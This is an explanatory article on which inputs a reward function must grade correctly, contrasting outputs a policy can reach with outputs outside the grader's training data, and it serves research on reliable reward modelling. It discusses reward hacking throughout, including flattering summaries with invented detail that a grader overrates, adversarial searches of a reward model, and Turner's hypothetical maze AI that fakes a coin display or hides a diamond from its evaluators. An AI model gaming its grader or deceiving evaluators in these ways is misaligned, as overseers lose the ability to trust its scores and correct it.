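# Which Inputs Must a Reward Function Grade Correctly? Outputs a Policy Cannot Reach and Outputs Missing from the Grader's Training Data

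## Two ways an input can be unfamiliar to a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to something an AI system has done, so that training can make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Reward functions are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. Language model developers use them to make a model's answers more helpful, improve its code and discourage unwanted outputs.

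Almost any reward function for a complicated task makes mistakes somewhere. Nobody can check one on every input, since the possible texts of a single page far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Developers therefore have to decide which inputs the function must grade correctly and which it can get wrong without much harm. That decision depends partly on whether the reward function learned from examples that resemble the input, and partly on whether the system in training will ever produce the input. Researchers often use "out of distribution" for inputs that fail either test, which makes it easy to miss a difference that matters a good deal in practice.

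### Policies, graders and the training update

The policy is the model that developers are training. For each prompt or situation x, a policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. When a language model summarises a report, for example, a few summaries are likely and the vast majority are extremely unlikely, and each run draws one at random according to these probabilities. The base policy is the policy before training on the reward begins. For a language model, this is usually a network that has already learned to imitate a large body of text.

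Whatever computes the reward is the grader. It can be a person pressing a button, a written rule, or a test suite that runs a program and counts the tests it passes. It can also be a reward model, which is a grader learned from examples, usually from human preferences. To build one, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a function r so that the formula

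P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

agrees with the recorded choices as well as possible. Equal scores correspond to an even split between the two outputs. A lead of 1 corresponds to about 73% of people preferring the higher-scoring output, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. The fitted function returns a number for any prompt and output whatever, including pairs unlike anything people compared, and the number carries no sign of whether examples stood behind it.

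An output's true reward is the score it would get if someone judged it exactly as the designers intend. Designers only ever compute the grader's score, which is a different quantity. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) recommends treating the reward function as a proxy for the true objective, because it is impractical to write a function that captures a complex task perfectly. Goodhart's law predicts that optimizing an imperfect proxy helps the true objective up to some critical point and harms it after that.

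Training repeats a short cycle. The policy produces a batch of outputs for a prompt by random sampling, and the grader scores each of them. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline b, often the average of the batch, and adjusts the policy's parameters θ slightly. In the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of such algorithms, the adjustment for one sampled output is

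Δθ = η · (r(x, y) − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here η is a small step size, and the last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the policy mostly writes adequate summaries, which the grader scores at 0.5, and occasionally an excellent one, which it scores at 0.9, for an average of 0.54. With that average as the baseline, each adequate summary in the batch gets a factor of −0.04, which makes it slightly less likely, and each excellent one gets a factor of +0.36, which makes it more likely. After enough rounds, the policy writes excellent summaries most of the time.

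The sum includes only sampled outputs. On average, each output contributes terms in proportion to its probability, so an output with probability 0.1 contributes a hundred times as many as one with probability 0.001. An output that never appears in a batch contributes none, so its score has no direct effect on the policy, whether or not the score is correct. The output's probability can still change indirectly because all outputs share the same parameters. Raising the probability of one summary also raises the probability of others that the network produces by similar computations.

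Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued for taking this mechanical picture literally. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes reward as shaping the computations in a network, and denies that trained networks will come to value the reward signal itself above all else. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise the trash and put it away. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) considers a network learning to play Pac-Man. The network receives negative reward for touching ghosts and positive reward for touching dots, and its predictions about each action shift accordingly. Turner points out that a programmer could overwrite and restore the reward function's code between two updates without changing the trained network, because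 the code affects training only through the numbers it supplies to the updates.

### A comment that split "out of distribution" in two

The same essay prompted the distinction between the two kinds of unfamiliar input. It criticizes a two-stage strategy for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers want. Designers first find an objective that captures what they want (outer alignment) and then produce a system that pursues it (inner alignment). Turner objects that the first stage requires what he calls robust grading, a grader that stays correct even when a very capable system searches for ways to get a high score from it. He is 95% confident that any such objective will have inputs that score high for reasons unrelated to what the designers meant to measure. The space of inputs is exponentially large, and the real-world tasks that matter have no precise definition.

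An example in the essay's appendix shows why such inputs might or might not matter. A person trains an AI to run through mazes towards a gold coin, watching through one-way glass and pressing a reward button whenever the AI seems to have reached the coin honestly. The AI could fool this grader by replacing the window with a convincing display showing footage of a gold coin, while it touched a silver one in the real room. Turner thinks the existence of this trick does no harm if training produces an AI that goes for gold coins. In the dialogue around the example, a character who represents the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agrees in principle but still expects that designers in practice would have to worry about such inputs and supply more reward data to rule out silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception.

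A commenter on the essay accepted part of the case against robust grading but thought that Turner's own accounts of successful training, including one about an AI that learns to value diamonds, still depended on some robustness. The commenter then distinguished two extremes of out-of-distribution inputs.

The first extreme, "out of the generator", consists of situations that "have no coherent reason to happen in our universe". Someone would find them only through random sampling, a deliberate search for adversarial examples, or a similarly artificial process. The commenter's example is a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes the viewer into enjoying kicking puppies. Such a sequence may exist, but nothing in the ordinary course of events would lead anyone to it.

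At the other extreme, inputs that are "out of the dataset" are absent from the training data, but the data strongly imply that they exist or could easily come about. One of the comment's examples is a series of YouTube videos that teaches knitting. A model might never have seen those videos, but anyone who knows that people knit and post lessons online would expect them to exist. The other example is an avocado chair. DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI announced in 2021, could draw armchairs in the shape of an avocado. The commenter assumed that its training data contained no such pictures. The data did contain avocados and chairs, and combining them was a small step.

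The distinction matters for training because, as the commenter describes it, a system acting in the real world constantly brings its grader new situations that are "out of the dataset." These situations follow from how the world works, and a system with a good model of the world could foresee many of them. The comment's example is an AI that has hidden a diamond from the equipment that evaluates it. The designers would want the AI to be rewarded for being near a diamond, but the grader gives no reward because it cannot detect the diamond. The commenter thinks the reward function must keep tracking the intended goal in such cases. Turner disagreed and asked why one should think so.

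### From what the world can produce to what a policy can produce

The "generator" in the comment is the lawful world as a whole, which produces every kind of situation. That definition is too broad for developers training one particular policy, because the policy will never produce most of what the world can. A model that writes text summaries will not make a knitting video. The appendix to Turner's essay gives a human example, in which someone who likes candy and has sworn off dentists never collects any reward data from a dentist's office, even though dentists' offices are ordinary places.

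In a footnote to the essay, Turner reports a similar view from Paul Christiano, one of the originators of training on human preferences. After reading a draft, Christiano replied that reward need not capture exactly how good an action is. In Turner's paraphrase, it would be enough for reward to correlate with human judgement "on reachable states" so closely that the AI could not predict where the two differ.

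An output is reachable if the policy has a non-negligible chance of producing it at some point, given the training method and the amount of sampling; otherwise it is unreachable. An unreachable output can still have a nonzero chance, since language models normally give some positive probability to every string of text.

An input can also be outside the grader's data, meaning that it is unlike anything in the examples the grader was trained on. A written rule or a test suite has no training examples, so the closest equivalent is the range of cases its writers had in mind. A grader may still score an input outside its data correctly. A reward model can generalize well to a summary of unusual length, just as DALL-E generalized to avocado chairs. A grader can also score an input inside its data incorrectly, for instance because similar training examples were mislabelled. In a later reply, the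 commenter mentioned trainers who accidentally show the AI cubic zirconium instead of diamonds, an ordinary labelling mistake that would be well inside the data.

The two properties can vary independently, which gives four combinations. An invented example includes all four. A policy has to summarise one report, and its possible outputs fall into six kinds. The probabilities are the base policy's, and the true reward and the grader's score both range from 0 to 1.

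| Summary | Base probability | True reward | Grader's score | In the grader's data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adequate | about 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2. Excellent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3. Long and flattering, with invented detail | 10⁻³ | 0.2 | 1.0 | no |
| 4. Excellent, in an unfamiliar format | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 | 0.3 | no |
| 5. Gibberish that happens to score high | 10⁻³⁰ | 0 | 1.0 | no |
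| 6. Expert-written, in a style the policy does not use | 10⁻¹² | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |

The adequate summary and the excellent summary are both reachable and covered by the grader's training data. The policy writes summaries like these all the time, people compared many like them when the developers built the reward model, and the model scores them correctly.

The flattering summary and the one in an unfamiliar format are both reachable, but they are outside the data, so the grader has no similar examples to draw on. It will still have to score them, because a million samples from the base policy should include about a thousand of the first and ten of the second. The grader scores the flattering summary 0.8 above its true reward, which is an overestimate. It scores the summary in the unfamiliar format, the best of the six, 0.7 below its true reward. These two summaries correspond to the commenter's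 "out of the dataset".

The gibberish, like the brainwashing lights, is unreachable and outside the grader's training data. Its grading error of one point is the largest in the table. The base policy produces it with probability 10⁻³⁰, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it, but someone who searched the reward model directly for high-scoring strings might well find it.

The expert-written summary is unreachable for the policy but is in the grader's training data. The comment has no name for this combination because it covers only out-of-distribution inputs. The combination arises when developers collect examples from a source other than the policy, such as professional writers. The grader scores such a summary correctly, but the policy has about one chance in a trillion of writing it on any given attempt. Developers may have paid a lot for these examples, which don't directly help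 the grader score the flattering summary or the one in an unfamiliar format correctly.

Ordinary spot checks would probably miss the problem in this table. Under the base policy, the grader's average score and the average true reward are both about 0.54 and differ by less than 0.001. A developer who sampled a hundred summaries and graded them by hand would have roughly a 90% chance of finding every score correct.

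## Working out which outputs a policy can reach

Even an unreachable output usually has a positive probability, because of the way language models generate text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

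An exponential is always positive, so every token has a positive probability of coming next, however low its logit. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that they practically never appear in a finite sample.

Probabilities of exactly zero come from the rules that developers put around the network. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, for example, the sampler keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest, so an output that needs a discarded token becomes impossible. A length limit rules out every longer output. An agent without a web browser can't publish a video, whatever text it writes. A temperature below 1 makes rare tokens rarer without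 removing them. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 1,000 to 1 against a token become 100,000 to 1. These settings protect a grader only if they apply when the policy produces the outputs that the grader scores.

For everything else, reach is a matter of degree. It depends on how probable the output is and how hard the training method searches.

### Which probability to use

A single long text nearly always has a negligible probability, even if it is typical of the policy. Wu and colleagues measured a small reasoning model whose answers to mathematics problems averaged about 10,400 tokens, with an average uncertainty of 0.44 nats per token. (An event of probability e^−k counts as k nats.) Multiplying the two gives about 4,600 nats, so a typical answer had a probability of very roughly one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, even though the model produced an answer of this sort on every attempt.

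Reach therefore has to apply to kinds of output, and the probability of a kind is the total probability of all the outputs in it. Wu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all correct answers to a question. Someone checking a grader would instead add up the probabilities of all outputs that share a grading error, such as flattering summaries with invented detail. Each of the six rows in the summary example is one such kind.

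Researchers can find the probability of a particular text without waiting for the policy to write it. In a procedure called teacher forcing, they feed the text into the model, read off the probability of each successive token, and multiply these probabilities together. The product is a lower bound on the probability that the policy writes any text of the same kind, since other texts of that kind add to the total.

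*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used this procedure to study how reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model finds to arithmetic problems. The researchers scored 1,530 valid solutions that a solver program had constructed, once early in training (step 25) and once late (step 275). Between the two, the opening segment, up to the first arithmetic operator, lost 4.50 nats per token, so each token became about 90 times less likely on average. The rest of each solution lost only 0.28 nats per token. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the model's own failed attempts, the model reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time.

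A few tokens at the start can account for most of an output's improbability. If a user's message or a retrieved document happens to contain those tokens, the policy could reach the output. An estimate of which outputs a policy can reach may therefore be wrong for prompts other than the ones used to make it.

### Sampling, selection and penalised training

The simplest case is a policy that produces N independent samples, each of which the grader scores. If a kind of output has probability p, each sample misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

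1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of seeing an output with probability p at least once in N samples is close to Np when Np is small and close to 1 when Np is much larger than 1. The change happens when p is around 1/N. In a million samples from the base policy, the expected number of expert-written summaries is 10⁻⁶, and for the high-scoring gibberish it is 10⁻²⁴. At a billion samples per second, it would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe to have an even chance of seeing the gibberish once.

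Whether an output seems reachable can depend heavily on the number of samples. Wu and colleagues gave the same small reasoning model a set of dice problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The model solved none with one attempt each, 48% with 1,024 attempts and all of them with 8,192. A developer who tried each problem a handful of times would have wrongly concluded that the model could not produce correct answers. Deployment can involve far more samples, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain.

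Failing to see an output only puts an upper limit on its probability. After N samples without seeing it, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. For 8,192 samples, the bound is about 1 in 2,700. The unfamiliar format, at 1 in 100,000, would usually be missing from a sample of that size. Plain sampling also can't rank the outputs it misses. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if the probability is far below 1/N, the sample average is almost always zero and can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

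The formula assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. If pₜ is the probability of the output when the policy draws sample t, the chance of seeing it in a run of N samples is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N. Updates from other outputs would have to raise the gibberish's probability by more than twenty orders of magnitude before it could appear in a run of a million samples.

A second way of using the grader is best-of-N selection. The policy draws N outputs, the grader scores them all, and only the highest-scoring one is returned to the user or kept as a training example. An output has to be drawn before the grader can select it, so the chance of returning it is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. The exact probability depends on the output's rank. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no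 two outputs have the same score, it is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all N draws score at or below y, and subtracting the second removes the cases in which none of them reaches y's score.

The third method trains the policy for reward but charges it for moving away from the base policy. The charge uses the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the base policy π₀, in nats:

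KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Training then aims to maximise the average reward minus β times this divergence. The policy that does so exactly has a known form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is at least exp(r/β) for the lowest-scoring output, so no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

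The table applies all three measures to the summary example.

| Summary | Expected number in a million samples | Chance that best-of-100 returns it | Probability at the penalised optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adequate | 899,000 | 0.00002 | 0.14 |
| 2. Excellent | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 3. Long and flattering | 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.023 |
| 4. Excellent, unfamiliar format | 10 | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
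| 5. High-scoring gibberish | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 6. Expert-written | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

The flattering summary becomes 95 times more likely under best-of-100 and 23 times more likely at the penalised optimum. The gibberish has the same top score, but the policy cannot reach it in either case.

The summary in the unfamiliar format has the lowest score of the six, so best-of-100 returns it only if all hundred draws are of that kind. The grader still has to score such a summary about once every thousand batches of a hundred. An output can therefore reach the grader even if it is almost impossible for it to be the final result.

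### Permitted outputs and discoverable outputs

The formula for the penalised optimum gives the policy that training would reach if it could use every output's score. Actual training uses only the scores of outputs it has sampled. An output can therefore have a substantial probability in the optimal policy, or fall well within a limit on KL divergence, even though no feasible amount of sampling would find it.

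Suppose that developers allow the policy to move 10 nats from the base policy. Consider a policy that writes the gibberish with probability α and otherwise behaves like the base policy. If q is the base probability of the gibberish, the divergence is very nearly

α · ln(α/q) + (1 − α) · ln(1 − α)

With q = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 0.15, the first term is about 10.1 and the second is about −0.1, so the budget would allow a policy that writes gibberish 15% of the time.

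Best-of-N sampling with the same budget gives a very different answer. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had often treated as the exact value. Best-of-60,000 therefore moves the policy by at most about 10 nats, but its chance of returning the gibberish is below 10⁻²⁵.

The two answers differ because the KL divergence needed to make an output common grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of samples needed to find it grows in proportion to the rarity itself. If the gibberish had a base probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁰, the divergence needed to write it 15% of the time would roughly double, but finding it by sampling would take 10³⁰ times as long.

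In the example, the penalised optimum never gives the gibberish much probability, however small β is. The gibberish and the flattering summary have the same score, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the gibberish stays 10²⁷ times less likely than the summary. But if the grader scored the gibberish at 2 and β were 0.01, practically all of the optimum's probability would be on gibberish. A real training run would still be very unlikely to reach that optimum, because the score of 2 could not affect any update until the policy had written the gibberish.

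*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) formalises this difficulty with the coverage coefficient. This is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of a response's probability under the penalised optimum to its probability under the base policy. Informally, it is the number of responses someone would have to draw from the base policy to get a high reward by chance.

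The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that has a high reward and a low probability under the base policy. The learning algorithm can sample from any policy in a given family, but it gets no information about a response until it has drawn it. It can search the parameters for a policy that makes the hidden response likely, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of parameters, or it can sample from the base policy until the response appears. When there are enough parameters, the number of samples needed is at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or an exponential in 1/β, whichever is smaller. The algorithm can avoid this bound only by requesting rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text.

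This is a worst-case result for a simple family of policies, so it doesn't show that every rare output is this hard to find. Foster and colleagues also prove that exploring token by token can be much more efficient under additional assumptions. For example, an output made of a hundred tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A search for it needs only a few hundred attempts if it gets feedback after each token on whether the output is on the right track, but about 10³⁰ if it gets feedback only at the end. A low total probability is therefore strong evidence that blind sampling won't find an output, but weaker evidence that training won't find it when the training method rewards intermediate steps.

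### Searching the grader's inputs directly

All of these calculations assume that the policy writes the outputs and the grader only scores them. Some methods instead use the grader to search for outputs. If the grader is a neural network, a search can compute how its score would change with each token of a text, replace tokens accordingly and repeat. The policy then doesn't affect which texts the search tries.

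In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran such a search on Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model for chat assistants, because sampling is an inefficient way to find extreme rewards. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on texts of 133 tokens and took about eight hours of computing. The highest-scoring text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama 2-chat, their base policy. This is a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸², so no feasible amount of sampling from the base policy would have produced the text.

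Kwa and colleagues also calculated that a policy writing this text 1% of the time would need 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the base policy and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting high-scoring outputs from the base policy would raise it far more for the same divergence. In this case, the search found an output that sampling could not, but the output's score was too low to justify the divergence under a KL penalty.

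A planner can reach unusual inputs without using gradients. An analysis from Conjecture, an AI safety company, distinguishes direct optimizers from amortized ones. A direct optimizer scores specific candidates and picks the one with the highest score, as a planner does with possible courses of action before it acts. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to actions, as the policies described so far do.

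What a planner can reach depends on how it generates candidate plans. If it draws N plans from an ordinary policy and takes the best, it is doing best-of-N, and the same limit of Np applies. If it can build any plan in some space and improve it step by step, that space and the quality of the search limit what it can reach. An overestimate anywhere in the space can determine which plan an exhaustive search chooses, even if no policy would ever have proposed that plan. Turner's objection to designs that depend on robust grading concerns systems that search for high scores in this way.

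Real searches are not exhaustive, and they work best when partial progress shows up in the score. Parulekar and Liu describe a standard technique for estimating rare events, adaptive multilevel splitting, which makes this explicit. It sets a series of rising score levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, with the rare event at the top, and uses the identity

P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_K₋₁)

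At each level, the algorithm discards the candidates that don't reach it, copies the survivors and varies the copies. The algorithm can split an event with probability 10⁻³⁰ into thirty steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. With a thousand candidates per step, the search handles tens of thousands of candidates instead of 10³⁰, though it must also do the work of varying the copies.

The method fails if nothing distinguishes a near miss from any other text. Wu and Hilton compared several ways of estimating how often small language models predict a particular token on randomly generated inputs, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random samples. Methods that used gradients to search for inputs that produce the token did much better than plain sampling. For the rarest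 tokens, however, Parulekar and Liu report that such searches often find no such input, even though some exist, and return an estimate of zero. A search that finds no grading error is therefore better evidence that none exists than an error-free random sample is, but it doesn't prove it.

### A one-in-a-googol success

An exchange on an alignment forum shows how the phrase "out of distribution" can obscure these differences. One participant imagined pressing the buttons of a video game at random for 20 minutes. Only one run in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) gets past the first mini-boss and earns a reward above 7. Someone collects a million random runs to learn the distribution of runs and rewards, and all of them earn 7 or less. The participant asked whether a successful run with a reward of 30 is out of distribution.

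He saw an argument for each answer. The procedure was set up to learn the distribution of all random runs, which includes the successful one. But every run used for learning came from the low-reward part of that distribution, and a player who had seen only that part would find the next stage of the game entirely new.

The exchange had begun with a question about conditional sampling, which means fitting a model to the distribution and then sampling high-reward runs from it. The first participant said this would amount to optimization if the model had learned the true distribution, but that in practice it never would, because high-reward runs are too rare to appear in the data. The other participant argued that even the theory doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate on these runs. Guarantees about fitted models depend on having many samples similar to the case in question, and an exponentially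 small part of the distribution has an exponentially small effect on how well the model fits. The two agreed that the data contain almost no information about successful runs, and differed mainly over whether to assume that the distribution had already been learned.

We can answer the original question by looking at reach and data coverage, without deciding what the phrase means. A million random runs have about one chance in 10⁹⁴ of including a success, so in practice random play cannot reach a successful run, and the data for any model or grader trained on those runs will not include one. Both are true here because the same random process produces the attempts and the training data.

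When something other than a random policy plays the game, an output can be reachable and still be missing from the grader's training data. A practised player beats the mini-boss routinely, so that player can reach successful runs, but a grader trained only on random play has no examples of them. A planner that searches the fitted model for runs with a reward above 7 can also find one without relying on lucky button presses. The model will predict a reward for that run, but no run in its data got far enough to test the prediction.

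## Finding where the grader's data stop and how it errs beyond them

While a policy is being trained, the grader has to score whatever it produces, including kinds of output that nobody labelled for the grader's training data. How far developers can trust those scores depends on which outputs the grader's training examples cover and how accurate the grader is on the rest.

### Who wrote the graded examples

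The simplest way to find where a reward model's training data stop is to look up who wrote the examples. The table lists six public preference datasets, as Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) describe them in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | Claude | People |
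| Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | Pairs of chatbots | People |
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | Several language models | GPT-4 |
| Nectar | 365,000 | Five language models | GPT-4 |
| Summarisation | 92,000 | Language models and Reddit users | People |
| WebGPT | 13,000 | People and models using a web browser | People |

A developer who trains a new model with a grader built from one of these datasets is relying on judgements of text that other authors wrote. The new model may write much as they do, but someone has to check whether it does.

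It helps to record which model wrote each labelled answer, because a developer can then count how many came from models similar to the current policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The record shows that Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma" and that GPT-4 wrote the longer answer that the user preferred.

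Some methods also need to know how probable each answer was under the model that wrote it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with reward models that learn from one policy's outputs and then score a policy that moves steadily away from the first. Its correction gives more weight to old examples that the current policy is likely to produce, and it needs the first policy's probability for every example. Developers can't compute that probability later if they no longer know which model wrote the text.

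Many developers now use a general-purpose language model as the grader and give it written instructions. They usually can't look up what data the model was trained on, so they have to test it to find the limits of its competence. They can at least record the instructions, scoring rules and thresholds, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends.

### The coverage coefficient

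Let μ(y) be the share of the grader's data that belongs to a kind of output y, and π(y) the probability that the current policy produces that kind. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C = max over y of π(y) / μ(y)

The coefficient from Foster and colleagues in the previous section compared the penalised optimum with the base policy to measure how hard good outputs are to find. C instead compares the policy with the grader's training data, and it limits how much worse the grader can be on the policy's outputs than on outputs like its training examples.

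Let e(y) be the size of the grading error on y, ignoring its sign. The average error under the policy is then

Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ (π(y)/μ(y)) · μ(y) e(y) ≤ C · Σ μ(y) e(y)

The first step multiplies and divides by μ(y), and the second replaces every ratio with the largest one. The last sum is the average error on the data, which developers should measure on examples they held back from training. If this error is 0.02 and C is 5, the average error under the policy is at most 0.1. If C is 50, the bound is 1, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1 because the error can never exceed 1 anyway.

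The error can be that large. Suppose the grader has an error of 1 on 2% of its data and 0 on the rest, so its average error is 0.02. If the policy produces only outputs from that 2%, in the same relative proportions, each is 50 times as common as in the data, and the average error under the policy is 1.

In the summary example, suppose the grader's data consist of 60% adequate summaries, 30% excellent ones and 10% expert-written ones. Under the base policy, the largest ratio among these kinds is 0.899/0.6, or about 1.5. But the flattering summary has a positive probability under the policy and a share of zero in the data, which makes C infinite. The gibberish alone would also make C infinite, even though the policy will never write it, because C does not depend on whether the policy can reach an output.

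A more useful bound takes C over only the kinds that appear in the data and assumes the maximum error of 1 on everything else:

average error under π ≤ C · (average error on the data) + (probability that π produces a kind outside the data)

The grader makes no errors on its data in this example, so only the last term matters. It is about 0.001 for the base policy, 0.023 for the penalised optimum with β = 0.1, and 0.095 for best-of-100. Almost all of it comes from the flattering summary and practically none from the gibberish. The actual average errors are about 0.0008, 0.018 and 0.076, respectively.

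The bound based on the largest ratio can also be too pessimistic when only a rare output is badly covered. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average ratio over the policy's outputs, Σ π(y)²/μ(y). The average error under the policy is at most the square root of the product of this average ratio and the mean squared error on the data. Suppose the grader that is completely wrong on 2% of its data grades a policy that produces one kind of output 1% of the time, when that kind makes up only 0.02% of the data. The largest ratio is 50, so the first bound is still 1. The average ratio is about 1.5, so the second bound is about 0.17.

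Huang and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. They measure the grader's error on the base policy's outputs, so the base policy stands in for the data. The coverage coefficient describes how well the base policy covers a better policy. When the coefficient is 16 or more, any method of choosing outputs with an imperfect grader has a case in which it falls short of the better policy's true reward by at least a quarter of the square root of the product of the coefficient and the grader's mean squared error. With a coefficient of 50 and a mean squared error of 0.02, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

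Developers have to estimate the ratios, and comparing the probabilities of individual texts doesn't work well. If two models differ by only 0.01 nats per token, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer differ by a factor of about 10⁴³. Developers get better estimates by comparing how often each kind of output appears in a sample from the policy and in the data. They can also train a classifier to tell policy outputs from outputs in the data, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a probability p that an output came from the policy, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a ratio of about 50. Neither method can find a kind of output that is too rare to appear in the sample.

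### How accurate graders are outside their data

An infinite coverage coefficient removes the guarantee, but the grader may still be right. For example, if the true reward and every candidate grader were straight-line functions of length, correct labels at two lengths would determine the score at every other length. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a generalised coefficient that accounts for the range of possible reward functions and can stay finite when the largest ratio is infinite. But nobody knows the right range for a large neural network, so developers have to measure how well the network generalises.

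Lin and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. A small model trained on UltraFeedback picked the preferred answer in 74.4% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, about the same as the 74.1% for a model trained on Arena. On HH-RLHF it scored 58.0%, compared with 70.4% for a model trained on HH-RLHF and 50% for guessing. Both test sets were outside its training data, so a developer could not have predicted from that alone which one it would grade badly.

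Across the study's three language models and three training sets, accuracy averaged about 10 points lower on the outside datasets. Part of this gap may come from differences in how hard the datasets are or how consistent their labels are. Lin and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities can then serve as an implicit grader, which lost a further 3 points on average outside its training data.

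An earlier experiment changed the prompts and the responses separately. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model trained on English summaries and machine-translated its test examples into French, Spanish and German. They also measured calibration, or how well a grader's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated grader is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons.

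| Language of the test examples | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Translated responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The shift in responses did much more damage than the shift in prompts. Translation can also blur the difference between two summaries, so the grader may account for only part of the drop.

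LeVine and colleagues then moved the text gradually away from the training data by changing random words. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed more, its confidence fell too, and it became better calibrated than on ordinary text. They don't claim that random word changes resemble any real shift, and it is unclear whether the original preferences still apply to badly scrambled summaries. The pattern is still a reason to worry about plausible outputs just outside the data, since a policy is most likely to produce these.

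Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*) tested a grader on a policy that was changing during training. The grader is a 27-billion-parameter language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers that four models gave to mathematics problems, then used it to train a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. The calibration error was 4.8% on the labelled answers and 7.4% on 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B. The grader's average probability for these 25,600 answers stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below their true accuracy throughout the run, so overall it slightly underrated a policy whose answers were missing from its calibration data.

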